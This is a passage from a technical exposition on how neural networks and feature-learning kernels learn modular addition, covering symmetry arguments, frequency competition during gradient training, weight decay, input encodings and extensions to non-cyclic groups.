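Mohamadi and colleagues show that, because one-hot inputs have no order, renaming the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers with three arbitrary permutations doesn't change the results of training, on average over random starts. Permuting the network's weights in the same way cancels the renaming. Gradient descent and Adam both preserve this correspondence at every step, and independent random starting weights are equally likely in any order.

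Modular addition is equivariant under p² combinations of shifts, but the training procedure is equivariant under all (p!)³ renamings. A scrambled addition table is therefore exactly as hard to learn as an ordinary one, and the network must learn the cyclic order from the training answers.

A learner with a fixed kernel can't do this efficiently. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that if a kernel method treats all renamings alike, its expected squared error is at least half that of predicting zero everywhere, unless it trains on some constant fraction of all p² pairs. They prove this by counting dimensions.

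1. Because the method treats all renamings alike, its expected error on the addition table equals its average error over all renamed tables.
2. With n training pairs, the kernel machine can only combine np functions, one for each training pair and each of the p scores. The kernel is fixed before the labels are known, so these same functions have to serve for every renamed table.
3. A table consists of p³ numbers, one for each combination of a, b and c. Its constant part accounts for only 1/p of its squared length. The remaining parts of the renamed tables are spread so evenly over different directions that np functions capture, on average, only about n/p² of the squared length.

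The share of the squared length that remains as error is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²) · exp(2/(p−1))

For p = 61 and training on half of the pairs, this bound is 0.47. A kernel machine that fits its training pairs exactly makes all of its error on the other half, where its squared error is at least 93 per cent of the error from predicting zero, so it has learned almost nothing about unseen sums. The bound doesn't directly limit accuracy, because the right answer can have the highest score even when the squared error is large. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem.

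The theorem covers the first iteration of an RFM, when M is the identity. The similarity of two pairs then depends only on whether they share their first number and whether they share their second. Each answer appears just once in every row and column of the addition table, so the training pairs that share a number with an unseen pair never have its answer, and similarity to them is misleading. From the second iteration on, M depends on the training labels. The theorem excludes kernels chosen this way, so its bound no longer applies.

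Networks can escape it too, but only when their weights have moved far enough from their starting values. While the weights stay close to those values, a wide network behaves roughly like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked this kernel and found that it changed very little until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed a great deal. Starting with smaller weights shortened or removed the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing.

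Mallinar and colleagues doubt that a switch between two phases explains grokking in general. In the RFM, the features improve steadily from the beginning, and most of their measures of the features also improved early in neural networks. The two accounts differ on when the features start to form, but both require the learner to replace its initial, fully symmetric measure of similarity with one that reflects the answers.

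### Training data with too much symmetry

Selecting training pairs at random breaks the shift symmetry, which looked like a small flaw in the argument from symmetry but is essential for the RFM.

Suppose the training set contains all p² pairs. If the RFM starts from the identity matrix, its fitted scores are equivariant under every shift of a by s and b by t. G is therefore unchanged when the rows and columns for the first input shift by s and those for the second shift by t. Since s and t are independent, these shifts can move any entry of C to any other position, so all entries of C must be equal. Every later iteration starts with the same symmetry, so the RFM can never form the striped block with complete data. Only p of the p² shifts leave a striped block unchanged, and because the algorithm involves no randomness, the choice of training pairs has to break the symmetry under the other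 shifts.

Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. They trained an RFM for p = 61 on all pairs except the 61 of the form (a, a), then tested it on those 61. It got every one wrong. When they removed one random pair from the 3,660 training pairs, the Gaussian version's accuracy rose to 98 per cent. The quadratic version reached 62 per cent after they removed 100 random pairs and 91 per cent after 200.

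The same kind of reasoning explains the first failure. Multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero m and then adding the same s to both leaves the set of pairs with a ≠ b unchanged. The answers change in a consistent way, and these maps can turn any two different numbers into any other two. C therefore has one value on its diagonal and one value everywhere else. Such a matrix is circulant, but it commutes with all permutations, so it does not single out a cyclic order.

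Tomàs and colleagues also removed training pairs (a, b) together with their mirror images (b, a). Accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed. Shifts generally don't preserve these smaller training sets, so the calculation above doesn't cover them. The remaining symmetry is the swap of a and b. On the evidence of these and similar experiments, they conclude that an RFM fails when a symmetry of the task also preserves the split into training and test pairs.

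Networks depend less on an irregular training set because their random starting weights already break the symmetry. For example, He et al. trained on every pair and still found a single frequency in each neuron.

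## How gradient training picks frequencies when symmetry favours none

The random starting weights that break the shift symmetry also determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. When p is prime, the task can't determine this, because modular addition has another symmetry that can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

### A symmetry that permutes the frequencies

Multiplying a, b and their sum by the same nonzero number m modulo p keeps the sum correct, a symmetry the margin calculation already used. With p = 7 and m = 3, for example, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4. Renaming the numbers this way changes a neuron's frequency. If u(a) was cos(2πka/7), the new weight at a is u(3a) = cos(2π·3k·a/7), a wave of frequency 3k. Frequency 1 becomes 3, frequency 3 becomes 9, which is 2 modulo 7, and frequency 2 becomes 6, which is the same as 1 for real waves, so the three frequencies form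 a single cycle.

Since renaming the numbers doesn't change the results of training on average, each frequency has the same chance of ending up in a given neuron. The same holds for sets of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 for p = 113. Doubling these gives 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43 (counting k and p−k as one frequency), so their training procedure was just as likely to end with that set.

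If the modulus is not prime, the multiplier m must share no factor greater than 1 with it, or two numbers would get the same name. Modulo 15, renaming can only turn a frequency into another in its own class, and there are three classes: 1, 2, 4 and 7; 3 and 6; and 5 alone. The symmetry doesn't relate a frequency's chance of being picked to the chances of frequencies in other classes.

Giving each frequency an equal chance doesn't explain why a neuron ends up with only one, since a neuron that contained all of them equally, like those in the lookup table, would also favour none.

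### Equations for one frequency at a time

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the early course of training from statistics of the training data. Their network has two layers with separate input weights u and v, and it trains on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay of strength λ. They assume that all weights are small. The network then gives every answer a probability close to 1/p, and a smooth activation function is approximately c₁h + ½c₂h². To leading order, the gradient depends on the data only through conditional probabilities, which they call probability signatures. Given one input number, these are the probabilities of

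- each answer;
- each value of the other input number;
- each combination of the other number and the answer.

In the complete addition table, any two of the numbers a, b and their sum are independent, as the comparison with word embeddings showed. As a result, the linear part of the activation function contributes nothing at this order. Only the combinations have any structure. If the first number is x, the second number y always comes with the answer x+y. Written as a matrix, this table is a shift by x places, divided by p. The weights of each neuron then follow

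du(x)/dt = C·[Σ_y v(y)·w(x+y) − p·v̄·w̄] − λ·u(x)

where v̄ and w̄ are the averages of v and w, and C is a constant proportional to c₂. The equations for v and w are similar.

The shift matrices all commute, and the Fourier modes are their common eigenvectors. The shift by one place has p different eigenvalues, so no other basis diagonalizes it. Taking the Fourier transform of the equations turns the sum over y into a product. For every frequency other than 0,

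dû/dt = C·ŵ·v̂* − λ·û

dv̂/dt = C·ŵ·û* − λ·v̂

dŵ/dt = C·û·v̂ − λ·ŵ

where * denotes the complex conjugate and all three coefficients belong to the same frequency. Each frequency in each neuron evolves on its own, at first unaffected by the other frequencies or the other neurons. The constant C is the same for all of them. The constant part of the weights (frequency 0) gets no push from the data and can only decay.

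These equations also imply that an activation function with c₂ = 0 should fail. Wang and colleagues found that networks with a linear activation function could hardly fit the training data, and that networks with tanh, which is antisymmetric and so has no quadratic term, had very low accuracy on unseen pairs. Quadratic and ReLU networks generalized when the weight decay was right. The derivation doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but a test by He and colleagues suggests that the even part of ReLU plays the same role. They replaced the activation function in their trained ReLU network for p = 23 without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level, with x or x³, which have no even part.

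### Why a small lead grows

Suppose that û, v̂ and ŵ all have the same absolute value r at some frequency, and that their phases are aligned. The three equations reduce to

dr/dt = C·r² − λ·r

With C = 1 and no weight decay, the solution is r(t) = r(0)/(1 − r(0)·t). If one frequency starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at t = 49, while the second is still at about 0.02. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 51. If both start ten times smaller, the ratio is about 500 when the larger one reaches 1, so smaller starting weights give purer waves. The ratio grows less when the starting values are close. With starting values of 0.02 and 0.019, the second frequency has reached 0.28 at t = 49.

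A frequency's lead widens because of the square in the equation. In a two-layer linear network, the product has two weights instead of three, so the amplitude would grow at a rate of C·r. All frequencies would then grow by the same factor, and a two-to-one lead would stay two to one. The squared growth rate is the dynamic counterpart of the cubic objective that Morwani and colleagues maximize.

According to the formula, r becomes infinite at t = 1/r(0), which is 50 for the leading frequency. Real weights do not become infinite. The equations stop being accurate once the weights are large, and the push from the data weakens as the network starts to get the answers right. The blow-up time is still useful for ranking the frequencies. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the simplified equations, the frequency with the earliest blow-up time takes over the neuron.

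Weight decay adds a threshold. With λ = 0.015 in the same example, a frequency grows only if it starts above 0.015. The one that starts at 0.02 now reaches 1 at about t = 91, by which time the other has shrunk to 0.005. More generally, a frequency survives only if it would have blown up before t = 1/λ without weight decay, which is 66.7 here.

### Phase alignment

Random weights also start with random phases. Let D = φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ be the misalignment between the two input phases and the output phase at one frequency. Each amplitude grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two and to cos D, so a frequency with D above 90 degrees at first shrinks. Meanwhile D changes at the rate

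dD/dt = −C·sin D·(BG/A + AG/B + AB/G)

where A, B and G are the absolute values of û, v̂ and ŵ. The bracket is always positive, so D moves towards 0. It could stay at 180 degrees, but any deviation grows, and random starting weights hit that value exactly with probability zero. Training therefore reaches the same phase relation as the margin calculation.

He and colleagues had analysed this process earlier for a quadratic network in which both inputs share their weights. They assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency and equal input and output amplitudes. If R is the factor by which the output amplitude has grown, then

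sin D(t) = sin D(0) / (R·(2R² − 1))

Doubling the output amplitude therefore divides sin D by 14. This brings a neuron that starts 90 degrees out of alignment to within about 4 degrees, and growth by a factor of 3.7 reduces sin D to 0.01. The phases can thus align while the weights are still small enough for the simplified equations to hold. In an experiment with p = 23 and starting amplitudes of 0.02, the phases aligned before rapid growth began.

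ReLU neurons behaved similarly, but with some leakage into other frequencies. After 30,000 steps, one neuron that started with only frequency 1 had small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at frequencies 2 and 3 in its output weights.

### The lottery among frequencies

When He and colleagues let each neuron start with random weights at all frequencies, one frequency came to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its random starting amplitudes and misalignment. In the neuron they plot, the dominant frequency had started with a comparatively large amplitude and a small misalignment. When they varied both quantities, the amplitude after 10,000 steps was higher for a larger starting amplitude and for a smaller starting misalignment.

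Their theorem about which frequency wins covers only the case where all frequencies start with equal amplitudes. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then wins with high probability. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that when all phases are already aligned, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude wins. With real random weights, frequencies differ in both amplitude and misalignment, and the one with the largest amplitude may not have the smallest misalignment.

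The blow-up time settles such conflicts. For three equal amplitudes that start at 0.02, with C = 1 and no weight decay, solving the equations gives these times:

| Starting misalignment | Blow-up time |
|---|---|
| 0° | 50 |
| 60° | 54 |
| 90° | 61 |
| 120° | 73 |
| 150° | 102 |

An aligned frequency that starts at 0.015 blows up at time 67. This is later than a frequency that starts at 0.02 with a misalignment of 90 degrees, but earlier than one that starts at 0.02 with a misalignment of 120 degrees. Moderate misalignment causes only a short delay because the phases turn quickly, whereas a frequency that starts near 180 degrees is delayed much longer. With a weight decay of 0.015, the frequencies in the first three rows would survive and the other two would die out.

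Wang and colleagues tested how well the simplified equations predict which frequency becomes dominant in a neuron. They trained 50 neurons with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on the complete table for p = 7, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, because p = 7 has only three frequencies. The result is good evidence that the starting weights determine the dominant frequency, but the problem is very small and the result leaves out the neurons that never developed one.

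### Exponential suppression and equal chances

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies a variant of gradient flow that keeps the length of each weight vector fixed. This prevents amplitudes from blowing up, so a frequency can grow only at the expense of the others. If r₁ and r₂ are the amplitudes of two frequencies with aligned phases, their ratio obeys

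d ln(r₁/r₂)/dt = K·(r₁ − r₂)

for some constant K. The lead grows slowly while the amplitudes are similar. Once the winner holds almost all the weight, r₁ is nearly constant and r₂ nearly zero, so the ratio grows exponentially. Theorem 5.3 turns this into a bound on the time the winner needs to outgrow every rival by a given factor. The bound depends on the initial lead only through a logarithm, so shrinking the lead from 10 per cent to 1 per cent delays the outcome by a fixed amount. For the phases, the theorem proves exponential alignment in a neuron that starts with a single frequency. It doesn't treat alignment and competition together.

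Theorem 5.1 in the same paper describes the whole population of neurons. It applies to commutative groups of odd order, including Z_p for every odd p. It assumes that both inputs use the same weights and that the starting weights are spread uniformly over a sphere. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the winning frequencies are uniformly distributed over all nonzero frequencies. The input phases are uniform on the circle and independent of the frequency, and each output phase is twice the input phase.

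The proof uses the simplified equations for small weights, which have the same form and the same constant for every frequency. Exchanging any two frequencies changes neither these equations nor the distribution of starting weights, so every frequency has the same chance. For prime p, this already followed from renaming the numbers. Modulo 15, no renaming turns frequency 1 into frequency 5, but the theorem still gives them equal chances because the simplified equations are more symmetric than the task. In an experiment with this modulus and 1,024 neurons, all seven frequencies appeared nearly equally often. Independent draws would give each frequency about 146 neurons, with a standard deviation of 11.

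The theorem describes an idealized form of training in which the data are complete and a small fixed factor keeps the scores near zero while the frequencies compete. The factor grows only afterwards, with the weight vectors frozen. In ordinary training, the neurons start to affect one another as soon as the scores become sizeable. This happened in the quadratic networks that He and colleagues studied, where a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. ReLU networks didn't have this problem.

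### Weight decay and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on networks of 2,000 GELU neurons with p = 113. They trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and replaced a tenth of the training labels with random numbers. The outcome depended strongly on λ:

- With no weight decay, the networks fitted all the training labels, right and wrong, and got 0 per cent of the unseen pairs right.
- With λ = 0.0001, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on the correctly labelled pairs, the wrongly labelled pairs and the unseen pairs.
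- With λ = 0.0005, the networks still generalized well but forgot the wrong labels.
- With λ = 0.001, training failed to converge.

Most neurons' weight vectors shrank towards zero during training, while a few grew. Those that grew had most of their weight at one frequency. Correctly labelled pairs drove almost all of this growth, as the threshold predicts, because random labels give no frequency a consistent push.

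Weight decay isn't always necessary. Gromov's quadratic networks reached nearly the same single-frequency solution without it. The amount needed also depends on the optimizer. Wang and colleagues needed about a thousand times more weight decay with AdamW than with Adam for a similar effect, and He and colleagues used a value of 2 with AdamW. The threshold formula is derived from gradient flow and doesn't give the right value for these optimizers.

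He and colleagues describe a different role for weight decay, which is to clean up neurons that already have a leading frequency. They trained on 75 per cent of the pairs for p = 23. After 2,200 steps the network had memorized the training data, and each neuron had a leading frequency plus noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise while the leading frequency kept growing, and the error on unseen pairs dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force and the remaining cleanup was slow.

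Early in training, the loss on randomly labelled pairs also fell faster than the loss on correct ones. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting examples that share both an input number and a label. Two correct examples never share both, but random labels create such matches by chance. In a complete table with 10 per cent random labels, a randomly labelled pair matches about two other examples on average, and a correct pair about 0.2. A network can exploit these matches without combining its two inputs.

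### Training on part of the table

The equations assume the complete table, whereas most experiments train on a random part of it. Theorem 2 by Wang and colleagues estimates the difference. If a network trains on a fraction ρ of the pairs and a fraction α of its labels are random, the push from the addition table is multiplied by 1−α. There is also a random error that averages to zero over different training samples. For weights of size up to ε, its variance is at most a constant times

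((1−ρ) + α)/(ρ·p³) · (c₁²ε² + c₂²ε⁴)

The error may not be negligible at the start of training, despite the factor p³, because the push is also tiny then. For independent random weights, the products v(y)·w(x+y) have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a push of about c₂·ε²/p^{3/2}. The linear part of the activation function can produce an error of order c₁·ε/p^{3/2}, which is larger by a factor of about 1/ε. Under this bound, chance features of the sample could therefore still dominate at first. For the activation x², where c₁ = 0, the error and the push are of similar size.

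Once v and w form waves of the same frequency, the products no longer cancel and the push becomes stronger by a factor of about √p, roughly 11 for p = 113. Wang and colleagues compared the simplified gradient with the actual one in their networks and reported cosine similarities of 0.9 or more. The simplified equations can therefore describe much of the waves' growth even when a different process, such as memorization, comes first.

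### Whether the analysis presupposes Fourier modes

Wang and colleagues object that the theory of He and colleagues assumes from the start that Fourier modes matter for modular addition, because it expresses the weights as sums of those modes. Wang and colleagues instead derive the modes as the common eigenvectors of matrices computed from the training data.

The objection is only partly right. Any list of p numbers is a sum of Fourier modes, so writing the weights this way assumes nothing about what training will do. He and colleagues prove that the equations separate by frequency, which they would not do in an arbitrary basis. Their theorem on phase alignment makes a stronger assumption, that every neuron starts with a single frequency. It therefore can't explain why neurons have single frequencies, although the separate analysis of the lottery addresses that question.

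The derivation from data explains how one could find the right basis without having seen a trained network. It also applies to other operations, and Wang and colleagues use it to predict the basis for bitwise XOR. The mathematical reason is the same as in the original argument from symmetry, but the matrices come from the data, so the argument no longer needs a trained network to be symmetric. The eigenvectors still don't determine which of them a neuron learns. Both theories need the product of three weights to explain that.

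### How many frequencies survive

If neurons pick their frequencies independently and with equal chances, a wide network should use nearly every frequency. With n possible frequencies and N surviving neurons, the expected number of frequencies in use is n·(1 − (1−1/n)ᴺ). The table compares this prediction with four experiments.

| Network | Neurons | Frequencies in use | Expected from independent draws |
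|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, quadratic, p = 15 | 1,024 | 7 of 7 | 7 |
| He and colleagues, ReLU, p = 23 | 512 | 11 of 11 | 11 |
| Morwani and colleagues, quadratic, p = 71 | 500 | 35 of 35 | 35 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer, p = 113 | 512 | 5 of 56 | 56 |

The results from the two-layer networks fit both the lottery explanation and the margin theorem's prediction that all frequencies appear, so these experiments can't tell the two explanations apart. One possible test is to look at frequencies that only a few neurons have learned. If the margin matters, those neurons should grow larger to compensate.

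To measure how much the extra frequencies help, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with a fixed weight size and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 0.00000003 with eight, and it was lower still with all of them. The early equations don't include this benefit, since in them no neuron's growth depends on which frequencies the others have.

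The transformer is the exception. Its neurons must have influenced which frequencies the others learned. If its 512 neurons had drawn frequencies independently, they would almost certainly have covered all 56, but the transformer used only five. Weight decay can't explain this merely by killing neurons. Fifty survivors would still be expected to use 33 frequencies, and getting down to five would take only about five survivors, but most of the neurons had a clearly dominant frequency.

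The transformer's neurons probably come to share frequencies through the embedding. They all receive the numbers through one trainable table of vectors, whereas each neuron in the two-layer networks has its own weight for each number. A frequency that gains an early lead in this table becomes a stronger input to every neuron, which would strengthen it further. Chance would then select frequencies for the whole network rather than separately for each neuron.

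*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, fits this account. They predict that networks with trainable embeddings, or with more than one hidden layer, need a number of frequencies that grows only as the logarithm of p, and their experiments support the prediction. The comparison between the transformer and the two-layer networks is less conclusive on its own, because they also differ in their optimizers and in how much of the table they trained on.

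A short calculation shows why a number of frequencies logarithmic in p is enough. If we choose m frequencies k at random and score each answer by the average of cos(2πkd/p) over them, where d is its distance from the right answer, then the right answer scores 1. For any particular wrong answer, the expected score is slightly below 0, and the chance that the score exceeds ½ is at most exp(−m/8) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers. There are (p−1)/2 possible distances, so once m is larger than 8·ln((p−1)/2), some choice of m frequencies gives every wrong answer a score of at most ½. This gives 33 frequencies for p = 113 and 105 for p near a million. The bound is generous, since the transformer used only five.

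## Input encodings that favour some frequencies

With one-hot inputs, the random starting weights determine which frequency a neuron learns. In the idealized training that *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyses, every nonzero frequency is equally likely for odd p. *Alternating Gradient Flows* replaces the one-hot vectors with inputs that contain more of some frequencies than others. The task keeps its shift symmetry and the network still learns waves, but the network tends to learn the stronger frequencies first.

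### Shifted copies of a template

The template x is a list of p numbers with mean zero, and the code for the number a is the template shifted by a places. The network receives the codes for a and b and must output the code for a+b. Training minimizes the squared error over all p² pairs. One-hot encoding is the special case where the template, before its mean is subtracted, has a 1 in position 0 and 0 everywhere else.

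For any template, shifting a by s and b by t shifts the target by s+t, so the cyclic symmetry holds. The inner product between the codes for a and a′ depends only on a−a′, so the matrix of these inner products is circulant. Its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes, and its eigenvalues are |x̂(k)|², the squared magnitudes of the template's Fourier coefficients. For one-hot inputs, the eigenvalues are all 1 except at frequency 0.

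An uneven template removes the symmetry that turns one frequency into another. Renaming the numbers so that a strong frequency becomes a weak one changes the inner products between the codes, so the two frequencies no longer have to fare equally well.

### Dormant and active neurons

Two-layer networks that start with very small weights often learn in steps, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. *Alternating Gradient Flows* approximates this behaviour with a procedure of the same name that alternates between two phases.

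1. All neurons begin dormant, with weights so small that they hardly affect the output. The network's error (the target minus the output) is then nearly constant, and each dormant neuron changes independently of the others. Its weights turn towards the direction of greatest utility, which is the average inner product between the neuron's output and the error.
2. When a neuron's weights reach length 1, it becomes active. The active neurons then change together until the loss stops falling. The remaining error defines a new utility for the dormant neurons, and the first phase starts again.

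In a quadratic network, a dormant neuron of length n grows at the rate 3·U·n², where U is the utility of its direction. Doubling either the utility or the starting length therefore halves the time the neuron stays dormant.

### The cube of the template's spectrum

For a neuron with weights u, v and w, the utility at the start of training is

U = (2/p³) · Σ_{k≠0} |x̂(k)|² · û(k)·v̂(k)·ŵ(−k)·x̂(−k)

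With one-hot inputs, this is the sum that Morwani and colleagues maximized, up to a constant. The template enters three times, once through each input and once through the target, so it weights each frequency by |x̂(k)|³. A frequency that is twice as strong in the template has eight times the utility. (If the target stayed one-hot and only the inputs used the template, the factor would be four.)

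Theorem 5.1 shows that the best neurons of length 1 have a single frequency, the strongest one in the template, with the same amplitude in u, v and w. Their phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ + θ, where θ is the phase of the template at that frequency. As in the margin calculation, a single frequency is best because splitting a neuron's length between frequencies shrinks a product of three weights.

The theorem also says that the utility has no other local maxima, so that almost every neuron would turn to the strongest frequency. This part is wrong. Suppose a neuron is a pure wave at a frequency half as strong as the best one, and moves a share z of its squared length to the best frequency. With matching phases and balanced amplitudes, its utility changes by the factor

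(1−z)^{3/2} + 8·z^{3/2}

Relative to its value for the pure wave, the utility is 0.993 at z = 0.01 and 1.015 at z = 0.05. A small step towards the stronger frequency lowers the utility, so the pure wave is a local maximum too. The neuron turns to the stronger frequency only if more than 1/65 of its squared length is already at that frequency.

Random starting amplitudes therefore still affect which frequency wins each neuron, but the odds are unequal. In the growth equation dr/dt = C·r², the constant C is now proportional to |x̂(k)|³. A frequency with half the coefficient of another needs more than eight times the other's starting amplitude to win a neuron, which is rare. But if one coefficient is only 10 per cent larger than another, its C is 33 per cent larger, and the weaker frequency can still win with a moderately lucky start.

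### Three frequencies in three steps

The paper's experiment used p = 20, a quadratic network with 18 neurons and a template made of three cosine waves. Its Fourier coefficients were 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5, corresponding to wave amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Theorem 5.2 gives the size of each drop in the loss. If at least six active neurons share a frequency, they can reproduce that frequency's part of the target exactly, which lowers the loss by |x̂(k)|²/p. The 18 neurons are just enough for three groups of six.

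| Frequency | Template coefficient | Relative utility | Predicted loss before | Predicted loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 6.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The network learned the frequencies in this order. Its output first followed a single wave, shifted by a+b places, and then approached the template as the other two waves appeared. The power at each frequency stayed close to the curve the alternating procedure produced from the same starting weights.

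The other seven nonzero frequencies have no utility, because the template doesn't contain them. Here the encoding determines how many frequencies the network needs as well as their order.

The paper also gives a lower bound for the time of each drop. For neurons of equal starting length, the bounds for the three frequencies are in the ratio 1:8:64. The bounds assume that a neuron turns to its best direction instantly. This assumption becomes accurate for very small weights only when a neuron's output is a product of two weights. With a product of three, turning and growing take comparable time however small the weights are.

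### How well the procedure matches gradient flow

*Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that its procedure gives the same sequence of plateaus and jump times as gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. In these networks, the coefficient of each input is a product of two trainable numbers. Simulations support the same conjecture for fully connected linear networks, but the question is open for two-layer networks in general.

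The theorems on modular addition describe the two phases separately. The procedure activates one neuron at a time, but Theorem 5.2 assumes that a whole group with the same frequency activates at once. The squares u(a)² and v(b)² can also make active neurons change frequency while the loss falls, although the paper states that they keep it. Until the neurons cancel each other's squares, the squares can push a neuron of frequency 1 towards frequency 3, if the template contains frequency 3.

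Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, instead treat the constant frequency as an assumption. They prove it for the part of the output that multiplies all the inputs together. In their simulations, it held more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) proves how ordinary gradient flow behaves throughout training in a simpler network. Each neuron contributes u(a)·v(b)·w(c) to the score of c, so there are no squares to cancel, and the weights are complex. Every pair of a neuron and a frequency has a waiting time, equal to the blow-up time from its random starting weights divided by the strength of that frequency in the target. Going through the pairs from the shortest wait to the longest, and skipping any pair whose neuron or frequency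 is already matched, gives a matching of neurons to frequencies. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the loss converges to the staircase predicted by this matching.

For modular addition with one-hot vectors, all the strengths are equal and the order is random. The theorem also covers targets with unequal strengths, where the strongest component has an advantage but no guarantee. A network with too few neurons for all the components may miss some of the strongest ones.

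With real weights, the match is again a conjecture. The cosine and sine of one frequency then form a block, and reproducing it takes three such neurons. In a simulation by Yarotsky and colleagues with p = 5 and seven neurons, the network learned each nonzero frequency in three stages, which lowered the loss by about 10, 20 and 10 per cent of its initial value. The stages of the two frequencies overlapped. The pattern in the experiment with p = 20, where the loss dropped once per frequency, may therefore not hold for every architecture.

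### Longer sums and other groups

Marchetti and colleagues extend the analysis to sums of n numbers, using a degree-n polynomial activation function. The template now enters n+1 times, so the utility of a frequency is proportional to |x̂(k)|^{n+1}. A frequency twice as strong as another has 8 times its utility for sums of two numbers, 16 times for three and 64 times for five.

Their rule for an arbitrary finite group is that the network next learns the irrep with the largest value of

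‖x̂(ρ)‖^{n+1} / (C_ρ·d)^{(n−1)/2}

among those it hasn't learned yet. Here d is the dimension of the irrep ρ, and x̂(ρ) is the template's Fourier coefficient, a d-by-d matrix whose norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The constant C_ρ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others.

In Z_p with odd p, all irreps except the constant one have d = 1 and C_ρ = 2, so only the template affects their ranking. When p is even, the mode of frequency p/2 alternates between 1 and −1. Because this mode is real, it gets an extra factor of 2^{(n−1)/2}, which is 1.41 for sums of two numbers, so one-hot inputs are not quite neutral.

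For other groups, the rule favours irreps of low dimension. With one-hot inputs, every irrep other than the constant one has ‖x̂(ρ)‖ = 1, so the learning order depends on the dimension and C_ρ. Marchetti and colleagues tested this on D3, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which has a one-dimensional irrep (1 for rotations and −1 for reflections) and a two-dimensional one. The predicted advantage of the one-dimensional irrep rises from 1.41 for products of two elements to 4 for products of five. The delay between learning the two irreps also grew over this range, but the learning rate and initial weight size varied between runs, so the delays are hard to compare.

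The choice of templates also contributes to the clean staircases. Marchetti and colleagues spaced the coefficients widely because networks tend to learn irreps of similar strength at the same time and may never learn very weak ones.

In tests on cyclic groups, ReLU networks learned the frequencies in a similar order to networks with polynomial activations. So did networks with tanh for sums of three numbers and with GELU for sums of two. With tanh for two numbers and GELU for three, several frequencies appeared at roughly the same time. In both cases, the activation function's Taylor series has no term whose degree equals the number of inputs, so the product of all the inputs is missing.

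### What longer sums cost

An nth power of a sum contains the product of all n inputs, which the network needs, along with many terms that it has to cancel. Marchetti and colleagues construct an exact solution for Z_p with activation xⁿ that takes

(n+1) · 2^{n−1} · ⌊p/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. For n = 2, this is the six neurons per frequency from before. For p = 21, the number grows from 60 for sums of two numbers to 2,240 for sums of six. Sums of four numbers modulo 47 take 920 neurons, compared with the 2,944 in the theorem of Li and colleagues, although that theorem also guarantees the largest margin.

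This width is sufficient, but the paper doesn't prove that it is necessary. It cites a result that writing a product of n inputs as a sum of nth powers takes at least 2^{n−1} of them, so networks that compute each product exactly can't avoid the exponential growth. In 2,205 training runs, with p from 2 to 22 and up to 378 neurons, the boundary between success and failure roughly followed the formula. Somewhat narrower networks often still reached a low loss with partial solutions.

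Deeper networks can avoid the exponential width by adding two numbers at a time. A recurrent network can reuse the same two-number solution at every step, so its width doesn't depend on n. A network with several layers can add pairs in parallel, so adding eight numbers takes three layers instead of seven steps. In both constructions, the hidden layers connect only neurons that share a frequency, so depth changes the number of neurons but keeps the Fourier features.

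Marchetti and colleagues don't prove that training finds these deep solutions. But when they trained recurrent networks on pairs of cyclic numbers, the matrix between successive steps became approximately block-diagonal, with one block per irrep.

### What the encoding decides

Swapping two coefficients in the p = 20 experiment, so that frequency 3 has 10 and frequency 1 has 5, would preserve every shift symmetry of the task but change the predicted order to 3, 1, 5. The utility contains one number per frequency that shift symmetry does not determine, and the template sets it. The symmetry determines the candidate features, and the spectrum of the encoding ranks them. For the months, the co-occurrence statistics determined the ranking.

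The ranking determines the order of learning less strictly in modular addition than in word embeddings. In the embedding model, raising a wave's starting amplitude from 0.001 to 0.002 shortens the time to reach 1 by only 10 per cent. In a quadratic network, the same change halves the time. As the starting weights shrink to zero, random differences between them stop affecting the order in which the embedding model learns its waves. In modular addition these differences still matter, as Yarotsky and colleagues prove for complex weights, and the order is predictable only if the gap in the spectrum is large enough.

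## Groups other than the cyclic ones as a test of the explanation

Every irrep of Z_p is a wave, so experiments on modular addition can't show whether networks learn irreps as such or just tend to learn waves. Experiments on non-commutative groups can, because some of those groups' irreps are matrices that don't resemble sine waves. If representation theory explains the Fourier features, each neuron in a network trained on such a group should still represent a single irrep. This mostly holds in trained networks, but two research teams that studied the same kind of network disagreed about what its neurons compute.

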